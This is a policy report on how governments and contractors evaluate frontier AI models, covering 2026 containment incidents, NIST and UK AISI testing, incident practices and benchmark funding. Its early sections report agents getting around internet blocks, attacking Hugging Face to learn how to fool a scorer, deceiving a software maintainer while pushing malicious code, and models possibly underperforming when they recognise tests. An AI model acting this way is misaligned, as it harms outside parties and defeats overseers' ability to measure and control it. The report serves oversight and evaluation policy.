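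The UK's case involved a public evaluator, AISI. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

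UK AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | UK AISI |
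| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
| Time from the first break-in or other unsanctioned act against outsiders to discovery | 11 days | About 3 months | 3 days |
| What led to the discovery | A security alert | A review of old runs | A security alert |

### Models that misjudge the test or game its scoring

The Anthropic cases also show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it treats a situation as a test. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that it had reached a real company but continued. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, so they can't establish whether newer models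 behave better.

The greater concern for a capability score is that a model may recognise the test and hold back, which can make the score misleadingly low, just as weak elicitation can. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety when testers have made the task realistic and checked for odd patterns, such as a model solving hard tasks but failing easy ones of the same kind.

Models can also earn high scores without solving the task. In ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, many agents had already found how to get the required answers by cheating, but had read in public documents that the scorer might check how they got them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, Forlini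 reports. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

This episode is a reason for a government to keep its scoring program as secret as its questions, and to make sure every task has a solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (the company's later system card puts the total at 869). Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

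### Did the public evaluator do better?

UK AISI found its problem sooner than either company and stopped it quickly, apparently before it did real damage. But the institute was watching 122 runs, while Anthropic had more than 141,000 to review, and the outcome also depended on an alert maintainer the institute had never met.

UK AISI's decision to run its test was worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because it knew that it hadn't cut off internet access, while the two companies thought that they had. Its agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. That disclosure was a good reason to reconsider any test that combined advanced models, disabled filters and an open connection.

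One public case and a few private ones are too few to show which kind of evaluator is generally safer. Both kinds had similar weaknesses. None of the three organisations in the table had adequate live monitoring of the evaluation concerned, and each relied on containment assumptions it hadn't tested well enough against its latest models. A government building its own tests, or a university building them with a grant, would need the same controls as a company.

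Outside investigation has also been limited. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent records, but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This excludes the warnings in May and June, when better supervision could have prevented the attack. Anthropic and UK AISI have also been discussing reviews with METR. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find what in training caused such behaviour and to check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

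### The federal incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. Work on the subject had started before the summer's incidents. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for better preparation for AI failures, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem for NIST in May. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also drew on the NIST centre's experience of running secure tests.

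The National Law Review, a legal news site, describes the practices in detail. They fall into five stages:

- Prepare: assume that agents will find gaps in the controls, restrict their network access to approved destinations, and start a run only when senior staff have accepted the risk.
- Detect: monitor the agent, its software and the network in real time, and keep the agent away from the monitoring system.
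- Respond: preserve the evidence, stop the agents involved and pause similar ones.
- Recover: confirm that containment works before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident against the new controls.
- Report: notify affected parties, meet any legal duties to report, and share information with the NIST centre and the NSA.

Several of these steps address the summer's failures. If OpenAI had replayed the agents' earlier activity against its rebuilt service, it might have found that they could still reach the internet. UK AISI would have had an occasion to reconsider open access if senior staff had been required to decide again before each series of tests. Anthropic and Irregular might have discovered their misunderstanding if one of them had been required to show that the connection was closed.

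The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant action without being instructed to and compromises the operator's limits or human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. What OpenAI observed in May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify, because it had told its models to attack and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. However, the agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident.

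The ten practices are voluntary, and even an evaluator that follows them doesn't have to report a near-miss. The National Law Review's contributors expect them to become a standard for reasonable conduct in contracts and lawsuits. A government that pays for tests can already require the practices as a condition of funding.

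## Building tests inside government: NIST's centre and the UK institute

A government that wants to test AI models itself first needs access to them. By May 2026 the NIST centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, but it has published only a handful. The most detailed recent one covers a Chinese model, which the centre could test without anyone's permission.

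### From agreement to report

The evaluation of a closed American model starts with a voluntary agreement with its developer. In May 2026 CAISI, as the centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, which brought the number of participating developers to five. The new agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

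The developer then provides access, often to a version with weaker safeguards. When the centre tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a report dated July 2026, the system-level safeguards (filters around the model) were off, but the model-level safeguards (refusals trained into the model) were still on. Refusals could therefore lower a model's score. The centre used these models through cloud services and did not hold copies, so its test questions passed through computers that somebody else controlled.

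Evaluators from other parts of government may join in, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists whom the centre convenes from several agencies. NIST's staff know how to measure things, but an intelligence analyst or a weapons scientist is more likely to know which step has stopped real attackers.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes the centre's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Another agency would presumably lead a test built on secret information about weapons.

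Afterwards the centre tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen. Most evaluations have ended at this stage, without a public report.

### A Chinese model on the centre's own servers

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, where Z.ai could not see the questions. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, which made it less likely that a low score would only reflect a bad setup.

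The centre tested general ability, cyber ability, willingness to answer dangerous requests, and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. For cyber ability it used two public benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench is the set of 41 browser flaws on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles that the centre drew from a university's training platform.

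| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Z.ai had published no cyber scores of its own, so these results filled a real gap.

The centre also wanted to place GLM-5.2 among models that it had tested in earlier years, some of them on different tasks. It used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students and exam questions. Like the method in AI 800-3, it treats the logarithm of the odds of success as the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The centre fits this equation to all the results at once, which gives an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. It then stretches the ability scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

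ratio of the odds = 10^(lead in points / 400)

A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. If the weaker model solves 10% of tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds are 1 to 9, so the stronger model's are 10 to 9 and it solves 53% of them. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, the stronger one solves 91%. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which is enough to turn 50% into 64%. The scale measures how far one model is ahead of another, but it doesn't show the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

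It also reduces a model's skill in a whole field to one number. Opus 4.8 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on the browser flaws but 22 points behind it on the puzzles. An agency worried about attacks through browsers would want the separate results.

On the cyber scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. Anyone could download a model with roughly Opus 4.6's cyber skill about four months after that release. GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time, but still well behind the best closed American models.

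### How sure the centre could be

The centre qualifies its main findings with "probably" and gives a margin of error with each score. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the 285 puzzles, with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 45%. This standard error matches the formula that treats the puzzles as a sample of all similar ones (√(0.393 × 0.607) / √285 = 0.029), so it accounts for the chance that a different 285 would have been harder or easier.

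ExploitBench's standard error of 0.9 points looks too small. The same formula would give about that figure for 2,000 independent results, but the benchmark covers only 41 software flaws. The 16 signs of progress for each flaw are stages of one attack, so a model that gets stuck early will miss most of the later ones. A second report, dated two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, almost three standard errors from the earlier 21.4%, and doesn't explain the change. A small difference in the setup could be responsible. The main finding holds either way, because Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high.

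A larger uncertainty is whether the centre did enough to draw out the model's abilities. It limited each CTF-Archive puzzle to a million tokens, under a formula that gives less weight to most of what the model reads. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attack on its simulated company network, though it counts them differently. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A criminal with a bigger budget might get better results from GLM-5.2 than the centre did.

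The centre writes private tests, which gives it an advantage over a buyer who relies on public scores. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay somewhere between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The centre found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on this test. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so contamination isn't the obvious explanation for GLM-5.2's low PortBench score.

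### Refusals, and the missing biology result

GLM-5.2 refused most of the centre's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It never refused the centre's ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the stated malicious intent. An attacker who describes a break-in as a technical exercise may not need a trick to get past the safeguards. Someone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, so the centre treats its results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse.

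In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The centre measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so wrong instructions could score the same as correct ones. The centre reported no test of whether the model could troubleshoot a failed experiment or help a beginner in a laboratory.

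That may have been the right decision, but the published work is now much more useful on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. Because both benchmarks are public, an outside expert can check the cyber scores, dispute the margins and repeat the test.

### A small unit that keeps losing its directors

The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. According to Transformer, it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government computing, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out and normally has to be repaid.

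This money has to pay for more than testing American models for dangerous abilities. The centre also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, compares American AI with foreign AI, writes guidance and represents the United States abroad. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, it supports the evaluation of AI tools that federal agencies might buy. The centre has to divide the same specialists among several of these jobs.

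Transformer says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But it has also lost experienced people. Steph Guerra, a biologist who now works at RAND, told RAND (2026) that while at NIST she had built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security dangers. The country can still draw on her knowledge, but NIST may have to pay an outside organisation to use it.

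The centre has changed directors even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk describes as an Energy Department official from the first Trump administration, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Burns's removal points to a problem for any public tester. Many of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model learned it by working for a developer, which makes them look partial.

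The centre's findings also seem to have had little influence. In summer 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The centre's parent department formally took that decision. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which it describes as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers.

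### Exactly what stopped in June 2026

In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that the centre was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. Technical guidance also continued to appear. The centre had already taken down its May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on instructions from White House officials.

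Several publications from the centre or its partners carry later dates:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 16 October | Ten practices for AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Benchmark |
| 24 November | Draft on uplift studies | Guidance |

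The date on the GLM-5.2 report is probably not its publication date. The report cites a share valuation from 17 July, nine days after the date on its cover. NIST's list of AI news did not include the report in mid-November, but the centre was featuring it on its page by 24 November. The centre may have finished the work in July and waited four months to publish it.

This would help explain why the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The report was too sweeping, since the centre had already published the Kimi K3 assessment and the ten practices. But the centre doesn't seem to have published an assessment of any American model, released or unreleased, since June. It published such work when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST's records list two pre-release evaluations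 from that period that the centre carried out jointly with the British institute.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and a company might refuse to hand over an unreleased model if its rivals could read about it. But neither reason justifies withholding everything. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores, margins and methods without printing any exploits or biological questions. The October practices for AI companies include telling the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A public tester should arguably meet at least the same standard as the companies it tests.

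### A week to test Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 assessment is the best public evidence of how fast government testers can work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that date.

The institutes found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it took full control in none of the 41 cases, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On the British institute's 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a downloadable model could now sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network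 without help.

To test the model quickly, the institutes accepted a narrower evaluation. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based its place on the 400-point scale on ExploitBench alone. They say this is why its interval is wider than the other models'. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals would still rather have a rough answer on 23 July than a precise one in September. To produce an answer that quickly, the two institutes needed tests, computers and staff that were ready before the model appeared.

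### Search engines and faces

NIST's claim to this kind of work rests largely on its older measurement programmes. In the Text REtrieval Conference, which began in 1992, NIST gives research teams the same documents and search topics, and each team sends back the documents its system ranks highest. NIST pools the top results from all the teams, its assessors judge which are relevant, and one scoring program marks every system against those judgements. Teams can't tune their systems to the answers, because the assessors make their judgements after the teams submit their results.

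In its face recognition tests, NIST asks developers for their software and runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. It counts how often the software matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. A border agency can then compare products on the same photographs without relying on the developers' own claims.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, is a voluntary programme that applies this method to newer models. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* explains that outside organisations supply unpublished data and a meaningful task, developers submit their models, and NIST provides an isolated place to run them and a common scoring system. The first evaluations were due to start in August 2026, with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

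AITE's division of labour could be useful for dangerous subjects. A weapons laboratory or a cyber defence agency could supply the data and the task, and NIST could run the test without becoming expert in viruses or ransomware.

The rest of the comparison is weaker because the incentives differ. A face recognition vendor wants a high score and will send NIST the best version of its product. An AI developer has reason to hope for a low score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon, so the tester has to bring out the model's best performance. NIST's older programmes rarely needed that skill, which is one of the hardest parts of testing a frontier model.

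Correct answers are also harder to establish for cyber and biological harms than for face recognition. NIST can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person, but it can't check a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out. Photographs from border crossings closely resemble the ones a border agency will have to match, whereas forty simulated networks aren't a random sample of the world's hospitals. NIST also holds the face recognition software it tests, while the most advanced AI models usually stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Its long experience is most relevant to blind data, common scoring and error margins. Deciding what to test and getting a model to attempt the tasks require people from other fields.

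### What the British institute does differently

UK AISI is part of the government's technology ministry, not a standards body. It mainly tests frontier models and researches how to make them safer. According to MLex, it has tested more than 30 models. It found a way round the safeguards of every model it tested, although this took 40 times longer than it had two years before.

The published comparisons of its budget with the NIST centre's seem to disagree. The Associated Press says the centre gets about one-eighth as much, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. Most of the difference comes from the loan:

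| Source | Centre's budget | Ratio | Implied UK budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |

Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, and rounding or exchange rates could easily explain the remaining difference. The ratio of about eight is better for comparing the two countries' lasting commitments, and the ratio of about six for comparing what the two bodies can spend this year.

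Neither ratio covers testing alone, because UK AISI's money also pays for research grants. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff, and this is its main advantage. It has less than six times the money, so it has less than twice as much per employee, and that has to cover computing and grants as well as salaries.

Some government institutes write software that other testers use. The NIST centre ran GLM-5.2's agent tests with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing program, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with it. When two laboratories use the same program, fewer of the differences between their results come from how they ran the test. In practice, the program partly serves as a standard, although no committee had to agree on it. UK AISI has since released another free tool, optstop, which repeats each test until its result is precise enough.

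The institute also has close ties to the security services and the prime minister. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer, which reported these links, considers the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart, though neither has direct regulatory powers.

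OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities, but neither credits the NIST centre with any. This is probably partly due to the difference in staff. However, developers choose what to publish, and the NIST centre may have shared findings privately or in a classified setting. The reports are therefore better evidence that UK AISI does useful work than that the NIST centre doesn't.

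### What in-house testing is worth

The clearest reason for a government to do some of this work itself is access to classified information. Officials can tell cleared colleagues which step in making a weapon has stopped real groups, but they can't tell most university researchers. A test designed without this information may measure the wrong skill. However, outsiders may be unable to check a cleared team's best results.

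Continuity is another considerable advantage of building tests inside government, as long as the government provides it. The centre's scale of general ability draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 was possible only because somebody had kept the earlier results and methods. A public body should be better at keeping such records than a project whose funding ends after three years. The NIST centre kept its records through two changes of name and two departures at the top, but it is less clear that it could keep its staff through several more such changes.

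The centre's credibility depends on the audience. NIST sells no AI models, so a hospital has more reason to trust its results than a developer's. But the centre is also supposed to ensure American dominance of international AI standards and to resist foreign rules that it considers unnecessary. Z.ai could fairly object that this gives the centre an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind. The GLM-5.2 report eases some of this suspicion, because it also records that none of the publicly available attacks ever hijacked the model. British participation in the Kimi K3 assessment eases it further.

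Political control is the most serious weakness in the American case. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The British example shows that a tester can be close to the head of government and still publish unwelcome findings. UK AISI published an account of its own agents' misconduct during the July test, which must have been embarrassing. The two bodies differ more in whether politicians let them publish than in how close they are to politicians.

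Both are at a disadvantage on pay because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same small group of specialists and can offer them company shares, which a government can't, as well as salaries. A public body can offer early access to many companies' models and a chance to affect national policy, but that offer is weaker if ministers or White House advisers ignore the results.

Finally, neither government can count on keeping its access. UK AISI relies on memoranda of understanding between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and on a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Developers have reasons to cooperate. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes government expertise as helping to manage national security risks and build public trust. OpenAI has asked that the NIST centre get more resources and responsibilities.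 Companies may also prefer a technical agency to security officials who might delay a release, which gives the agency an incentive not to seem too difficult.

Special access brings its own danger, since the models in the British incident were versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The access is still worth having, because if a developer withdrew its cooperation, a government could test the released model only as an ordinary customer, with every filter switched on. A university working with a grant usually has only that customer access, unless the agency funding it can share its own.

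## Paying outside groups to build tests: grants, contracts and research agreements

When a US agency pays an outside group to build a test, the legal form of the arrangement depends mainly on the agency's purpose. Federal law requires a contract when the agency is buying something for its own use, and a grant when it is supporting work that benefits the public. An agency would therefore normally use a contract for a secret benchmark that only it will run, while a grant suits a benchmark that anyone can download.

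Agencies can also sign research agreements like those described earlier, or offer a bounty, or prize, for work that meets published criteria.

| | Grant | Contract | Bounty | Research agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | Mostly the applicant | The agency | The agency picks the subject, the entrant proposes the task | Both partners |
| Who owns the items | The recipient, with a licence for the government | Depends on the contract, but the agency can insist on full rights | Depends on the rules | Usually whichever partner wrote them |
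| Who may see them | Anyone the recipient chooses | Anyone the agency allows | At least the entrant and the agency | Both partners |
| What the agency receives | A report, and often a paper | Questions, answers and marking software | A finished task | Whatever the partners agreed |
| Who maintains the test | Often nobody, once the money ends | The builder, if the agency keeps paying | The agency | Whichever partner agreed to |

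These are the usual terms, and an agency can negotiate many of them. The licence that comes with a grant lets the government use the questions for its own purposes, but it is of little use if the recipient has already posted them online, where developers can collect them as training data.

### One biological benchmark, under a grant and under a contract

Suppose an agency is worried about people who have laboratory training but get stuck when an experiment fails. It wants 300 troubleshooting questions and has money for two years of work.

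If the agency offers a grant, it publishes a call for proposals on AI and laboratory biology, and a panel of scientists ranks the applications. The top-ranked one comes from a university group that has a large collection of cell images and proposes to test how well models interpret them. The agency gets a good test of something close to what it wanted. The group publishes a paper and posts most of the questions, because universities reward openness, and some of the questions soon turn up in training data. When the grant ends, the student who ran the project leaves. A reader later finds a mistake in the answer key, and nobody corrects it. Developers gradually stop reporting scores on the test, though nobody formally retires it.

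Under a contract, the agency must decide what it wants before work starts. Its staff describe the attacker and the obstacle, set the number and difficulty of the questions, and specify which computers the contractor may write them on. They also set an acceptance test. For example, the agency might pay only if a second group of specialists, who haven't seen the answer key, agree with 95% of the answers. The contractor delivers the questions, 100 spare ones, the marking software and a record of how human experts scored. The agency then runs the test itself and pays a yearly fee for corrections and replacements. When the test is retired, the agency publishes the harmless questions, locks away the rest and has the contractor delete its copies.

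The contract produces a more useful test only if the agency's specification is right. If its staff have picked the wrong obstacle, the contractor's 300 questions will test the wrong thing, even if they are excellent. Writing a good specification also takes the kind of expertise the agency hoped to find outside. The agency could reduce the risk of a bad specification by giving four groups small grants to write 30 sample questions each, trying all four sets on current models, and then offering a contract for the best design.

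### What NIST has paid for

The NIST centre has used contracts for its biological and chemical work. In October 2025, the consulting company Signature Science (2025) announced that the centre had chosen it for a basic ordering agreement to develop benchmarks of models' chemical and biological capabilities and safety. Such an agreement sets the terms in advance so that the agency can order work without negotiating each order from scratch. The orders are capped at $3 million, but the agency doesn't have to spend that amount. The biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) reports an earlier award from the centre for biological evaluations.

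The much larger $20 million award to MITRE for two centres, mentioned earlier, is mainly for work other than building tests. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* says the cyber centre will focus on helping providers of services such as water, electricity and internet access withstand AI-enabled attacks. NIST said in December 2025 that the centres would also develop evaluations, so they may produce some tests. But when NIST (2026) described the cyber centre's work in August, the main product was AI agents that detect attacks and repair the damage.

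NIST plans to run both projects for two years. If the $20 million covers both years, NIST is paying MITRE $10 million a year, as much as Congress gives NIST's entire AI testing unit. A test of whether a model can attack a water company could use some of the same simulated networks as a defensive agent, but someone would have to ask MITRE to build the test.

### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark mentioned earlier, came from a research agreement between the NIST centre and Scale AI. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025, and Scale released the benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026. According to FedScoop, Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale contributed experience in building tests, and the government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together.

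Experts prepared DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover molecule design, synthesis methods and the handling of chemical information. Scale says existing benchmarks focus on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or harm.

Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. For 600 questions, the formula for generalized accuracy gives a margin of about four points either way, so the experts' choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. The scores are Scale's own figures, and FedScoop's report doesn't give scores for named models.

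Models often rated the seriousness of a question's dual-use risk differently from experts, and they usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dual-use. Scale found no relationship between a question's balance of risk and benefit and whether models refused it. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to weigh risk against benefit, and so to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions much more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones.

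A model that flags a chemistry question for possible misuse and then helps the student who asked it may be doing what its developer intended, since much dual-use chemistry is legitimate. A model is harder to defend if its refusals are unrelated to the balance of risk and benefit.

*CyberDualEval* (November 2026), a cyber benchmark, supports this second finding. It takes 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities and splits each into three phases, for a total of 1,290. In the first phase the model analyses the flaw, in the second it writes code to prove that the flaw is real, and in the third it writes a working attack. Each answer is scored by how much it reduces the effort still needed for an attack. The models tested, both closed and open-weight, did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. Similar results in two fields make it less likely that DualChem's result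 was due only to odd questions.

Sehwag also said the team wanted to study how much uplift a beginner could get, but measuring that would take a trial with beginners.

Scale has kept the data private, so outsiders can't check the answer key. FrontierMath's many errors are a reason not to rely on expert review alone. The NIST centre could have independent chemists answer a sample of the questions and then publish how often their answers matched the key.

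### When the builder also works for AI developers

Since the government doesn't pay its partner under a research agreement, Scale must expect some other return. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop he hoped DualChem would be a "blueprint" and said Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cared about. A company may reasonably do one unpaid project to win paid ones later. But Scale also sells testing services to private companies, and it grew by preparing training data for AI developers. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with NIST became public, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale.

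A builder in this position might write lenient marking rules or delay an embarrassing result to please a customer. It might also exaggerate a danger, because a worried agency orders more tests. Knowledge of the questions could leak into the training data it sells, even if nobody intended this.

SecureBio, which builds tests, has mixed interests because its income comes from both governments and AI developers. Mueller and Donoughe's review of 2025 (*SecureBio AI*, 2026) lists American and European government contracts, a philanthropic grant, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and sales of licences and evaluation work to leading developers. SecureBio also gives developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they use to filter material out of a model's training data.

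Filtering training data could reduce a real danger, but it complicates SecureBio's role as a tester. Suppose a group gives a developer a list of 50 dangerous topics, then writes a test on the same 50. If the developer filters out those topics and the model's score drops from 60% to 30%, the agency can't tell whether the model has become much less useful to attackers in general or has only lost those 50 topics. Mueller and Donoughe describe the filtering work as hard to game. An agency could check by having another group write questions on neighbouring topics not on the list.

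There is no sign that SecureBio has softened its findings. In April 2026 it tested a pre-release model and reported that the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests. Income from several sources may also make a builder more independent, because no single customer can close it down.

Agencies couldn't easily exclude everyone who has worked for a developer, because there are few test builders. Both Scale and SecureBio work with the NIST centre, and their researchers also work with each other. Scale published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the computer trial with beginners described earlier, and Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, contributed to it. An agency can still require builders to disclose how much they earn from each developer, forbid them to sell its questions or close copies of them,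 and run the final test itself. Paying an outside auditor raises a similar conflict of interest.

### The European tender

The European Union has contracted out more of the evaluation process than the United States has. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, offered €9.08 million in six lots, five of them for specific risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post encouraging safety groups to bid, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here*, lists the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks at €1.8 million and the one for cyber offence at €2 million. These are tender values, and the final awards may differ.

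A consortium led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling, and the consortium has three subcontractors. Over three years, it will produce threat models and thresholds through workshops with the AI Office, build tests, assess frontier models and brief officials on new developments. SecureBio will adapt existing tests, including its virology test, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform.

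The full €1.8 million would give the consortium €600,000 a year for six organisations and four kinds of weapon. This may be enough to adapt existing tests and write a few new ones, but it wouldn't pay for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 people every time an important model came out.

The tender also requires tests that are "private to the Commission", according to the copy in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. A grant would rarely include such a condition. The AI Office can also act on the results, whereas an American contractor's test has no such authority behind it. The official notice, reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*, cites the office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and to ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

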